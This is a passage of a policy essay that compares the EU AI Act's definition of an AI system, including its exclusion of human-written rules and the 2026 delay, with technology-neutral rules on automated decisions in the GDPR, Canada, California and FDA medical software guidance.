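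This is probably the best reading of the recital, but it has two drawbacks. As with the rules for diverted flights, a programmer could rewrite the three statements as ordinary conditions, so whether the law applied would depend on programming style. The reading also fits poorly with the Commission's emphasis on the building phase, because an expert system does most of its inferring when it is used. The Commission answers that such systems "learn from knowledge" that experts encoded, which is a very loose use of "learn".

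Data Protection Report suggests that the exclusion may rest on a cruder principle, that the Act covers complex rules but not basic ones, whoever wrote them. That policy would at least be consistent if the Commission had said how complex rules must be for the Act to cover them.

A court would start with the article. The exclusion of human-written rules appears only in the recital, which can help judges interpret the article but can't override it. A company that relies on the exclusion would still have to persuade the court that its program doesn't "infer".

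### How the two sentences got there

Much of the tension comes from the Act's drafting history. When the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it defined AI mainly by a list of techniques in an annex. The list had three groups: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems; and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods. Any software that used one of these techniques to produce outputs for objectives set by people counted as an AI system. This definition clearly covered the scorecard, the tree ensemble and XCON. Whether it covered the committee's rule was unclear, because someone could call even two conditions "logic-based".

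*Artificial intelligence act*, a European Parliament briefing on the proposal, describes the Commission's aim as a "technology-neutral definition". The proposed definition was neutral among AI techniques, but it used a list of them, which a fully technology-neutral definition would not need.

A broad list makes it harder for a company to escape the law by replacing a neural network with a statistical formula. Minimize Regret's blog post *AI Regulation* (2021) said the list "includes everything, and that's great!" *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reported concerns that the definition was too broad and might still leave loopholes for companies.

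Several governments wanted a narrower definition. The Council of the EU, where they negotiate EU laws, circulated their comments in November 2021 (*Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2021). Denmark objected that the proposal covered common statistical systems that had been "around for decades". It wanted the definition to mention autonomy, as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) definition already did. It also asked for a recital clarifying that "codified rules" with defined inputs and outputs were not AI. It doubted that the Commission should be able to update the list on its own, since the definition determined the reach of the whole law.

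In the Council of the EU's wider table (2021), the Netherlands argued that a broad definition, a long list of techniques and broad high-risk areas would together catch algorithms with minimal risk to fundamental rights and overburden organisations, especially small firms. Ireland, in another Council of the EU table (2021), feared that the law would capture "ordinary automated processes" and suggested treating trained models and task-oriented knowledge as fundamental to AI.

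Denmark's position is the most revealing, because in the same document it called for a "technology-neutral" framework in which obligations follow the level of possible harm. A hand-written rule for refusing benefits could do great harm, yet Denmark wanted such rules excluded. Its argument for a narrow definition concerned what should count as "AI", and it offered no evidence that hand-written rules harm fewer people than learned systems do.

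The Council agreed its position on 6 December 2022, according to European Sources Online. It dropped the annex, removed statistical approaches, and moved machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches into the definition itself. It also required a system to infer how to achieve its objectives, and added a recital to exclude systems based on rules defined solely by natural persons. The European Parliament's position of June 2023 named no techniques and stayed close to the OECD's wording.

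The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, wrote its definition in 2019 for a set of non-binding principles. In November 2023 it revised the definition to include systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. Negotiators for the Council and Parliament reached a deal on the AI Act a month later and adopted the new OECD wording almost unchanged, to keep EU law in line with international practice. They moved the techniques to recital 12.

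The recital therefore combines the Commission's original category of logic- and knowledge-based AI with an exclusion much like the one Denmark had requested. Nobody settled whether the Act covers an expert system whose rules are all written by people. The vagueness did little harm in the OECD's voluntary principles, but a company that breaches the AI Act's high-risk duties can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

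### The Commission's attempt to draw the line

The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on the definition of an AI system. The European Commission (2025) approved a version in February 2025. Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) noted in April that the Commission had not yet formally adopted them. It did so on 29 July. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

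The European Commission describes four groups of systems that may fall outside the definition even though some of them infer "in a narrow manner":

| Group | Examples | Why they may fall outside |
|---|---|---|
| Improving mathematical optimisation | a model that approximates turbulence to speed up weather forecasts; a model that predicts network traffic so that a satellite can allocate bandwidth | they make an established calculation more efficient |
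| Basic data processing | a search for everyone who bought a product last month; a survey average; a sales dashboard | they follow fixed instructions or only describe data |
| Classical heuristics | a chess program that looks ahead and scores positions with a set formula | they apply predefined rules and don't learn from data |
| Simple prediction | forecasting a share price from its historical average, or tomorrow's temperature from last week's | a basic statistical rule can match their performance |

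Basic data processing is easy to square with the recital. People write the instructions, and the program carries them out.

The chess program is a harder case. It uses a method called minimax, which considers each possible move, the opponent's replies, its own next moves and so on. It then scores the resulting positions and chooses the move with the best result if the opponent also plays well. People wrote the search procedure and the scoring formula, but they didn't specify which move to play. This looks very much like reasoning from encoded knowledge, and the Commission's own list of logic- and knowledge-based techniques includes "search and optimisation methods".

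The Commission calls early medical expert systems a prominent example of AI, but later mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how to tell the two kinds apart.

The European Commission justifies the exclusions by the systems' limited capacity to "analyse patterns and adjust autonomously their output", but it also accepts that an AI system need not adapt after deployment. A frozen neural network doesn't adjust itself in use either, and it is clearly covered.

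Lawyers disagreed on how much this helped. Linklaters' *AI know it when AI see it* found "some assurance" that many traditional systems were not meant to be covered. Matheson's *EU Commission publishes Guidelines on definition of an “AI system”* said that businesses did not get the legal certainty they had hoped for.

### Is a credit scorecard an AI system?

For banks, the most important words in the guidelines are "linear or logistic regression methods", which the Commission lists as examples of well-established optimisation methods. The bank's scorecard was built with logistic regression. Data Protection Report points out that if the Commission means to exclude every system that uses regression, many lenders and insurers would escape the high-risk duties.

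The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, disputes that reading. It argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that the exclusion covers regression only where the aim is to improve an optimisation process. The Commission itself distinguishes adjustments that improve "computational performance" from those to a system's "decision making models". A bank that fits a regression to decide which applicants to refuse is making the second kind of adjustment.

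ICCL's interpretation fits the examples better. The weather and satellite models support a calculation without changing its purpose, while the scorecard makes the decision. It would also be strange for the Act to list credit scoring as high-risk and then exempt one of the industry's standard methods. Still, the passage is badly written, and a bank could cite it in good faith to argue that its scorecard is exempt.

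The exclusion of simple prediction systems, those "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", creates a further difficulty because it depends on how a program compares with other methods. On the FICO records, a form of logistic regression did better than the tree ensemble. If logistic regression counts as "basic", the ensemble might fall outside the Act on those records and inside it on others where trees do much better. The Commission's examples are nearly all simple averages, so it probably had much cruder methods in mind. But the result of a performance test can change when someone invents a better method, even if the program stays the same.

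### Do age and performance matter?

ICCL also objects to the Commission's reasons for the exclusion. The Commission suggests that use "in consolidated manner for many years" may indicate that a system does no more than basic data processing. ICCL replies that length of use should be irrelevant, and it finds performance an equally strange reason to exclude systems that the Commission admits may rely on machine learning. According to recital 12, an AI system goes beyond basic data processing by "enabling learning, reasoning or modelling". ICCL takes any one of the three to be enough, and regression is certainly a form of modelling.

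The best reply starts from the Act's purpose. Data Protection Report suggests that the Act may be meant for new technologies whose dangers people don't yet fully understand. Long use can provide that understanding. Banks and their supervisors have decades of experience with scorecards and know many of the ways they fail. Aviation authorities similarly trust conventional software partly because of its record in service. As for performance, a forecast based on last week's average temperature hardly needs a risk management system, and requiring one by law would waste time.

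This reply is reasonable for trivial tools but weak for decisions about people. An old method can reproduce bias as readily as a new one, and experience with regression in general doesn't show whether a particular bank's new regression reproduces its loan officers' prejudices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the Act, puts bias first among the risks that the high-risk requirements address.

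The Commission doesn't apply the age test consistently either. It counts "early generation expert systems" as AI, although developers have built expert systems for about half a century.

The Act also has a better way to spare trivial tools, by looking at how people use them. A weather forecast based on an average isn't high-risk unless it serves one of the Act's listed purposes or is part of a product's safety system. Even within the listed areas, Article 6(3) exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, such as those with a narrow procedural task. Data Protection Report advises companies, roughly, to ask first whether a tool's use is high-risk, and to consider whether it is an AI system only if the answer is yes. If companies follow that advice, the tool's purpose will settle most cases, and the definition of an AI system will matter mainly to companies trying to avoid the Act's requirements.

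### What a company gains by being outside

Suppose the bank builds the tree ensemble for its own use and accepts that it is a high-risk AI system. The bank would have to manage risks throughout the system's life and check the training data for errors, gaps and bias. It would need technical documentation, automatic logs and instructions for its staff, who must be able to oversee and override the system. The system would need an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

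Before using the system, the bank would have to carry out a conformity assessment, register the system in an EU database and assess its effects on people's fundamental rights. For credit scoring, the bank can do the conformity assessment itself. Once the system was in use, the bank would have to monitor it and report serious incidents. A refused applicant could ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision.

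None of these duties would apply to the committee's rule if it falls outside the definition, yet most would make just as much sense for it. Someone could log the rule's decisions, test its accuracy and explain its refusals, probably more cheaply than for the ensemble.

Only the Act's duties on training data presuppose a learned model, and Article 10 already makes an exception for high-risk AI systems developed without training one, applying its data requirements only to the data used for testing. An expert system covered by the Act therefore has fewer data duties under the same regime. Legislators could have covered the committee's rule on the same terms, much as the FAA kept its general safety duties for the Collins network but changed the evidence required to meet them.

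The argument for excluding human-written rules depends on which risks the requirements are meant to address. Besides bias, the European Union lists unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack, and lack of transparency. A committee's rule made up of two printed conditions is transparent and predictable, but it may still be inaccurate, since the committee could have chosen the 60 per cent threshold for no good reason, and it may still put one group of applicants at a disadvantage.

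A program outside the AI Act is still subject to other laws. These include data protection law, with its rules on automated decisions in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anti-discrimination law, and the rules on consumer and mortgage lending. Public authorities usually have to give reasons for their decisions, and the Netherlands, in its comments in the Council of the EU, wanted to prevent the AI Act from overriding this principle. Product safety and cybersecurity laws also cover many hand-written programs.

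The exclusion mainly removes duties that apply before anyone is harmed. A bank must not discriminate, however it makes its decisions. But the AI Act doesn't require the bank to check for bias in a rule written by a committee before using the rule, or to keep the records an applicant might need to prove bias.

### The 2026 delay

The high-risk duties have not started to apply. They were due on 2 August 2026 for systems with listed purposes, such as credit scoring, and a year later for AI in regulated products. The technical standards that companies need were late, so the EU passed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, three days after publication. The Commission had wanted the dates to depend on when standards became available, but, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus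 on AI has been published* (2026), the Council and Parliament insisted on fixed ones.

Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that introduces its scorecard in 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years without disputing the definition. Other parts of the Act have their own timetables. The law firm Cooley points out that the bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, so the definition already has legal effect.

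The Omnibus made a larger change for machinery. Manufacturers had complained that they had to comply with both the AI Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation. Most of the AI Act's high-risk provisions will no longer apply to machines directly. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Civil aviation already had a similar arrangement, and the Omnibus requires more aviation rules to take the AI Act's requirements into account. Cuatrecasas reports that Parliament had wanted to treat all the listed product laws this way, but the final text does so only for machinery.

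The definition matters less under this arrangement. A robot arm must meet the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements whether it runs on hand-written logic or a neural network, and using a neural network adds some extra requirements. If someone misclassifies the neural network as hand-written logic, the extra requirements are missed but the general ones still apply. No comparable product law covers a bank's credit rule.

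The Omnibus did not change Article 3(1). Its only changes to the Act's list of definitions were to redefine "safety component" and add two categories of company size. The Commission hasn't fixed its guidelines either. The July 2025 version still contains the passages on regression, length of use and performance that ICCL had criticised in February. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Act Update* that the Commission published further draft guidelines in May 2026, but those are about which AI systems are high-risk.

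Some high-risk systems must be assessed by an outside body, and the Omnibus introduces codes for the kinds of AI that each body is competent to assess. Machine learning has several codes, depending on whether a system processes images, text, sound or other data. Symbolic AI, expert systems, and AI based on search and optimisation share a single code. The codes don't settle which expert systems are AI, but unlike the guidelines, they are part of the Act. They make it very hard to argue that a system is outside the law simply because people wrote its rules.

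## The case for one set of rules: laws on automated decisions

A bank whose credit rule falls outside the AI Act still has to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions that computers make about people, whatever method the software uses. Canada's federal government and California's privacy regulator have adopted rules with a similar scope. People who favour technology-neutral rules want the law to work this way generally. They accept that learned systems differ from hand-written ones, but they don't think the difference should determine whether a person turned down by a bank or benefits office has any protection.

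### Harm, remedies and avoidance

Much of the argument comes from the dispute over the AI Act's definition of AI. When EU governments began to narrow it, two digital-rights groups, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, objected. They pointed out in AlgorithmWatch's *EU policy makers* that public authorities were already using fairly simple software to manage welfare payments and unemployment training, and that companies were using it to score people's creditworthiness. The groups wanted the Act to cover "every highly consequential, software-based automated system".

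Renda and Engler (2023), in *What's in a Name?*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CEPS, explain why simple software can do as much damage as complex software. Even the most rudimentary program can wrongly refuse someone because of a mistake in their file, and researchers have found racial and gender bias in programs going back to the 1970s. If nobody tries to explain a decision, a neural network is "equally opaque as linear regression to the affected person". Renda and Engler acknowledge that complex algorithms might cause such problems more often or make them harder to fix.

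The comparison of opacity holds only until someone attempts an explanation. The bank can show an applicant the committee's two conditions, but she would learn nothing from 10,000 decision trees. She sees neither unless the law obliges the bank to tell her something, so the comparison is still a good argument for a duty to explain both. The case for notice and appeal also applies to both. However the bank arrived at its 60 per cent threshold, she can contest a refusal only if she knows that a program produced it, learns the reasons and can reach someone with the authority to change it.

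A technical definition also gives companies a reason to switch methods. Renda and Engler expect some to choose a simpler program because the law doesn't cover it, even where machine learning would be more accurate. Others might train a model and then translate it into step-by-step code. In January 2025, 21 organisations repeated this warning in AlgorithmWatch's *Upcoming Commission Guidelines on the AI Act Implementation* because the translated system would do the same job and carry the same risks.

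Translating a learned model into written rules is easy enough for something like Hind and colleagues' two loan rules. But the AI Act, as the Commission reads it, would still cover the company, because the logic would still have come from fitting a model to data. To avoid the Act, the company would have to hide where its rules came from. Choosing a hand-written rule from the start is legal, and it harms applicants only if the rule judges them less well than the model would have.

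Technical definitions also become outdated. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) cites the OECD's original definition of AI, which mentioned predictions, recommendations and decisions. Software that generates pictures arguably does none of these, so EU drafters had to add "content". Renda and Engler fear that a definition based on inference will miss future methods in the same way. Their preference was less neutral than they suggest, though, because they were defending the Commission's original list of techniques, which officials could have updated quickly.

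Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, argued in 2022 that restricting the Act to "complex" machine learning could leave too little oversight, but she also warned against defining AI too broadly (Hertie School, *Joanna Bryson comments on potential implications of AI definition*).

### Article 22 and the credit bureaus

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *What is ADM?* (2025) describes this as a restriction with exceptions. A company may automate such a decision if, for example, it needs to do so for a contract with the person or the person has explicitly consented. It must then provide meaningful information about the logic behind the decision and let the person challenge the result.

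The article doesn't mention AI, models or training. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive already regulated automated decisions, as Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) notes, and the GDPR expanded the protection. So the approach has lasted three decades without a definition of AI. The difficult cases have been about what counts as a decision or an explanation.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A lender had turned down an applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked for details, the bureau outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the lender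 doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores and SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain them. This test depends on how much the score influences the outcome, so it could apply just as easily to a score whose points a committee had chosen by hand.

In February 2025, the Court ruled on a case in which an Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data. A complex formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed account of every step, because ordinary people can't use either. The company could instead say how far different personal data would have changed the result. If it claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the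 two sides' interests.

All three of the bank's lending programs could meet this standard, but with very different amounts of work. Under the committee's rule, the bank might tell an applicant that she would have qualified with card debt of 60 per cent or less. With the scorecard, it could tell her that moving from the highest debt band to the lowest would have added 21 points. For the tree ensemble, someone would have to run the model again with different figures, and the answer for one applicant might not hold for the next. The duty is the same in each case, and a learned system requires more work only where it is harder to explain.

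Article 22 has its own weakness, because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. *When is a decision automated?*, a study of migration and asylum systems, argues that legal definitions of automated decisions overlook the many systems that assist officials without replacing them. An organisation could try to escape the article by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The SCHUFA ruling makes this harder for scores that effectively determine the decision. Australia avoids the problem in a new duty to describe automated decisions in privacy policies. Macpherson Kelley, a law firm, says the duty will apply from 10 December 2026 to "automated, or semi-automated" decisions with significant effects.

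British law on automated decisions can still draw a technical line between systems, depending on what counts as a "decision". Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026) reports that, after a 2025 reform, the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, describes the rules as a "right of challenge with safeguards" in place of a prohibition. According to *Algorithmic Bosses*, a set of slides for lawyers, the regulator sees no "decision" where a program merely applies yes-or-no eligibility criteria, because no person or system has considered the case. On that view, the committee's rule might fall outside the law for much the same reason that it falls outside the AI Act.

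### Canada's directive

Canada has the most detailed neutral regime, although it binds only federal departments and so covers visas and benefits but not bank loans. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an automated decision system as any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". It names rules-based systems alongside regression and neural nets. A system that only gives an official a score or summary is covered, even if the official makes the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* recommended deleting the directive's definition of AI.

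Some rule-based systems are still exempt. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers rules that people developed using their own judgement, but not straightforward criteria set out in legislation. If a regulation limits a programme to adults, software that rejects applicants under 18 is exempt. If officials chose a savings limit because they thought it was a good indicator of need, software that applies the limit is covered.

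This distinction is sensible because legislators have already taken responsibility for the age limit, but nobody has yet done so for the savings limit. However, it relies on officials to recognise what the law prescribes. The people who ran Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly treated income averaging as a lawful way to calculate welfare debts.

Before putting a system into use, a department has to complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current questionnaire, which has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about the data account for 55 points and questions about the impact on people for 52. The nine questions about the algorithm, including whether it can explain its outputs and whether it will keep learning while in use, account for 15.

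The total, as a percentage of 169, determines which of four impact levels the system is given. The duties below appear in the directive's 2023 text and in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), which proposed amendments before the June 2025 revision.

| Level | Score | Expert review | Explanation | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | none | general, published | the system may make it |
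| II | 26–50% | at least one expert | to each person refused | the system may make it |
| III | 51–75% | at least one expert | to each person refused | a human must make it |
| IV | 76–100% | at least two experts | to each person refused | a human must make it |

A level III system also needs approval from the department's most senior official, and a level IV system needs it from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. At every level, departments have to test for unintended bias, monitor results and tell people how to challenge a decision.

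Suppose the program with the savings limit scores 90 points, or 53 per cent. That puts it at level III, so an official has to make the final decision. If the department replaced the limit with a learned model, the algorithm questions could add at most 15 points, or 9 percentage points, although the answers about data might also change. How the program works therefore counts towards the score, but much less than its effects on people and the data it uses about them.

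The scoring has two odd features. A department that earns at least 60 of the 75 points for reducing risk, through measures such as consultation and audit trails, can deduct 15 per cent from its risk score. The savings program would then drop from 90 points to 76.5, or 45 per cent. That would put it at level II, where it could refuse people without an official's involvement. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the right one. A department that doesn't understand its own system could therefore get a lower risk score, most likely when the system is opaque.

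Departments had until 24 June 2026 to make systems from before the 2025 revision comply, according to The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*. The rules still do not cover some public bodies, including the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes.

### California's spreadsheets

*Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope* (Joglekar, Mushahwar and Wagner, 2025) reports that the board of California's privacy agency approved rules for businesses in July 2025. The rules cover any technology that uses personal information to make decisions entirely or substantially in place of people. A business that uses such technology for a significant decision, such as hiring or dismissing someone, must tell people beforehand, explain the logic on request and, in many cases, let them opt out. Businesses already using the technology this way have until 1 January 2027 to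 comply.

The California Privacy Protection Agency had wanted to go further, and its drafts also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions. Business groups objected. One submission to the agency argued that it was trying to regulate human decisions under a power to regulate automated ones. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, complained that the drafts conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions. The agency narrowed the definition in May 2025.

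Under the final text, a technology substantially replaces human decision-making if a business uses its output without "human involvement". Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision (Faegre Drinker, 2025). Routinely approving outputs without analysing them doesn't count. These conditions are the same for rule-based and learned systems, but they are harder to meet for an opaque model because the employer has to find someone who can interpret its output.

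The rules exclude spam filters, spellcheckers, calculators, databases and spreadsheets, but only "provided that they do not replace human decisionmaking", as quoted by Syrenis, a company that sells privacy software. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* illustrates this limit with a business that uses spreadsheet formulas to determine which employees to dismiss. The agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* instead describes a business that runs regressions in a spreadsheet to find out what its best managers have in common. The agency treated both as covered technology, although a person would normally write the dismissal formulas, while the regression's coefficients would be fitted to data.

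The California Privacy Protection Agency also removed the term "AI" from the rules. Someone worried that companies would now describe their algorithms as AI to escape regulation, the reverse of the problem in Europe. The agency replied that the definition covers any technology that performs the function it describes, whether or not it uses AI.

An employer who keeps a qualified reviewer involved may escape the privacy rules but still face California's civil rights regulations on employment. According to Cooley's *AI in the Workplace* (2025), those regulations have applied since October 2025 to computational tools that make decisions or help people make them.

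### Overreach and missing duties

Laws on automated decisions leave out much harmless software, although critics say that broad rules burden a great deal of it. *How VADER is your AI?* (2024) objects that recent AI proposals would affect ordinary work in mathematics, statistics and engineering, and a law on automated decisions could reach further because it doesn't require the software to be AI. But a spreadsheet that adds up the month's sales doesn't decide anything about anyone, so such a law wouldn't cover it. Canada's guide also exempts spam filters, checks for empty form fields and cost calculations based on published prices, and Article 22 applies only to decisions with significant effects. Renda and Engler make the same point about the AI Act, under which the Commission expected fewer than 10 per cent of AI systems to be high-risk.

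These thresholds also need interpretation. People will disagree about whether an effect is "significant", and a small business may have to pay a lawyer to find out. But the disagreement is then about how a decision affects the person the law is supposed to protect.

Another objection is that predictable software needs less regulation even when the stakes are high. *How many neurons must a system compute before you can call it* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) classifies systems by adaptability and autonomy, and rates those that follow predictable rules under supervision as minimal risk. That may be right for a tool that an official checks every time. It is much less convincing for the committee's rule if the bank lets it refuse applicants unsupervised, since a predictable program will make the same mistake about everyone in the same position. The classification also leaves out the size of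 the harm.

Europe now has a similar dispute over regression. In 2026, some people suggested leaving linear and logistic regression out of the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*, the campaign group CDT Europe opposed this because such models can seriously affect people when companies and authorities use them for credit scoring, insurance pricing or welfare decisions.

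The more serious objection is that a neutral law may omit duties that are necessary only for learned systems. A right to reasons and an appeal helps one applicant at a time. It won't necessarily reveal that a model learned from loan officers' habits to count a second borrower against an application, because each explanation may look plausible by itself. Someone has to examine the training data to find such a pattern, and Article 22 doesn't require this.

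A law can add a duty to check training data without changing whom it covers. Canada's 2024 proposals would require departments to validate "the data used to train" a system as well as the data fed into it in use. A department with only hand-written rules would have no training data to check, but would still have to assess the system's impact and explain its refusals. The proposed duty briefly calls for relevant, accurate and up-to-date data, but gives far less guidance than EASA on how to decide whether the training examples cover the conditions in which a model will be used.

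Adding duties this way still requires lawmakers to define learned systems, at least for those duties. But misclassifying a model does less damage, as under the Machinery Regulation, because people who are refused still get notice, reasons and a way to appeal.

Renda and Engler's own proposal allows technical distinctions. They would keep a broad definition and have the EU's AI Office work with sector regulators to specify which techniques and applications are high-risk in each setting. Regulators could then treat a neural network differently from a points table in medicine but not in welfare, if the evidence supported that. The work would be slow and specialised, and Renda and Engler expect the office would need more resources for it.

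## Medical device software: function first, extra rules for AI second

Medical device regulators already work roughly as Renda and Engler suggest. They first ask what a program is for. If its purpose makes it a medical device, its maker must meet the same basic requirements whether people wrote the logic or a computer fitted it to data. Makers that use AI then face some further expectations.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include software intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. It sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers in every class must register with the agency, run a quality system and report injuries. For most moderate-risk devices, the maker must also show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. High-risk devices need approval based on clinical evidence.

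According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, AI-enabled devices also go through this system. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 of them since 1995. Most are classed as moderate-risk, and most are for radiology, cardiology or neurology. None appears to use generative AI.

### The four criteria for decision support

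In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed several kinds of health software from the legal definition of a device. One exclusion covers clinical decision support, meaning software that helps health professionals choose a test, diagnosis or treatment. A program has to meet four criteria to qualify. The FDA (2026) interprets them in non-binding guidance dated 29 January 2026.

| Criterion | Example that meets it | Example that fails it |
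|---|---|---|
| 1. The program doesn't process a medical image, a signal or a pattern of measurements | one blood glucose result from a laboratory | readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
| 2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information | a radiologist's written report | the scan itself |
| 3. It supports a health professional's decision without dictating it | a ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat | an insulin dose that an app calculates for a patient |
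| 4. The professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation | treatment options shown next to the guideline criteria that the patient meets | an alarm for sepsis, which calls for immediate action |

The first two criteria concern inputs. The FDA uses "pattern" to mean repeated measurements, and it accepts that single and continuous measurements lie on a continuum. In its examples, software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood tests can stay outside device law, while software that analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings can't.

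For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends the same disclosures whether software uses written rules or a learned model. Developers should state who should use the software and for which patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm. The description should summarise the general approach, and the agency's examples are "meta-analysis of clinical studies, expert panel, statistical modeling, AI/ML techniques".

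Suppose three companies want to sell a program that estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack. One has cardiologists assign points for smoking and high blood pressure, one fits a regression to hospital records, and one trains an ensemble of decision trees on the same records. These programs correspond to the bank's three lending programs. The AI Act's definition probably excludes the cardiologists' point system and covers the decision trees. Under the US criteria, all three companies must answer the same questions about inputs, users, urgency and explanation.

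Urgency matters because of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. A doctor may follow bad advice or overlook a problem that the software didn't flag. The FDA considers this more likely when time is short, so it treats software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as failing the fourth criterion, no matter how well the developer explains the software.

### Same technique, different status

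In some pairs of FDA examples, a small change to a program's input or purpose brings it under the agency's oversight. One program predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and the level of a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. Giving a single prediction arguably goes further than the third criterion allows. But the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements on programs that meet the other criteria when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate, and it includes this program among them.

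If the program instead predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA will oversee it as a device, even though the inputs are the same and a panel of cardiologists could have written either formula. The difference is how the doctor is likely to use the result. A doctor can look up the evidence before prescribing anything for a patient whose risk is high over the coming years, but will probably act before checking it if the patient may have a heart attack tonight.

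In another pair of examples, a program recommends an antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements here either, but it will if the program also diagnoses a bacterial infection by analysing spectroscopy data, which record how a sample interacts with light. Specialists could have written a lookup table for either version. The second version fails the first criterion because it takes in a signal.

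The information a program shows doctors can also be enough, alone, to change whether it counts as a device. The FDA describes two programs that search a database of clinical studies and rank approved drugs by the results, one for cancer and one for depression. The cancer program gives doctors the full study reports, summarises how strong each study is and identifies the ones that best match the patient, and it isn't a device. The depression program is a device because it doesn't provide the full reports or identify the closest matches. Its developer could probably take it out of device law by showing doctors more information, without changing how it ranks the drugs.

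Very simple hand-written software can therefore be a device. The FDA's list of devices includes software that checks a glucose monitor every 30 minutes and notifies a clinician of low blood sugar, which a programmer could write as a single condition. It also includes an insulin calculator for patients, which needs little more than arithmetic. The fact that humans wrote every rule is a reason to exclude a program from the AI Act, but the FDA doesn't consider who wrote the rules when deciding whether software is a device.

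The third and fourth criteria make sense as a way to sort software by risk, because they depend on whether a competent person could catch a wrong output before it affects the patient. The first criterion is harder to justify this way. A radiologist can look at a scan and disagree with the software about it, much as a doctor can disagree with a list of treatments. The FDA points out that such products "have been regulated as devices for many years", which helps explain why the criterion exists but is a weaker reason for keeping it.

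The statute also lets the government bring an excluded function back under device law, after a public comment period, if it finds that the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. This power doesn't depend on how the software works either.

### Does the review test favour written rules?

Although the wording of the fourth criterion doesn't favor either kind of system, developers of rule-based systems will often find it easier to meet. In one of the FDA's examples, a program lists treatments for kidney failure based on clinical guidelines and shows the doctor how the patient's details match the guidelines' criteria for each treatment. A rule-based system can produce this explanation with little extra work, because it reaches its answer by matching details to criteria.

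The FDA contrasts this with a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It is a device, for three reasons:

- The developer doesn't adequately disclose which information the program takes from the patient's record.
- Doctors can't find out whether the developer kept the training and test data separate, or how the cases were distributed by site, breast density and ethnicity.
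- Nothing tells the doctor which variables most influenced the recommendation.

The developer could fix the first two with better documentation. The third is harder for some models. In a points table, the variables that matter most are the ones that added the most points, but in an ensemble of trees, which variables matter most can depend on the comparison group, as it did in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated credit applications.

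The FDA describes in detail three programs that pass the fourth criterion, and it doesn't say that any of them were trained on data. It does say this of the mammogram program, which fails. This is weak evidence of a bias against learned systems, since the examples are only illustrations and the depression program fails without any mention of training. But the developer of a learned system won't find an obvious example to follow.

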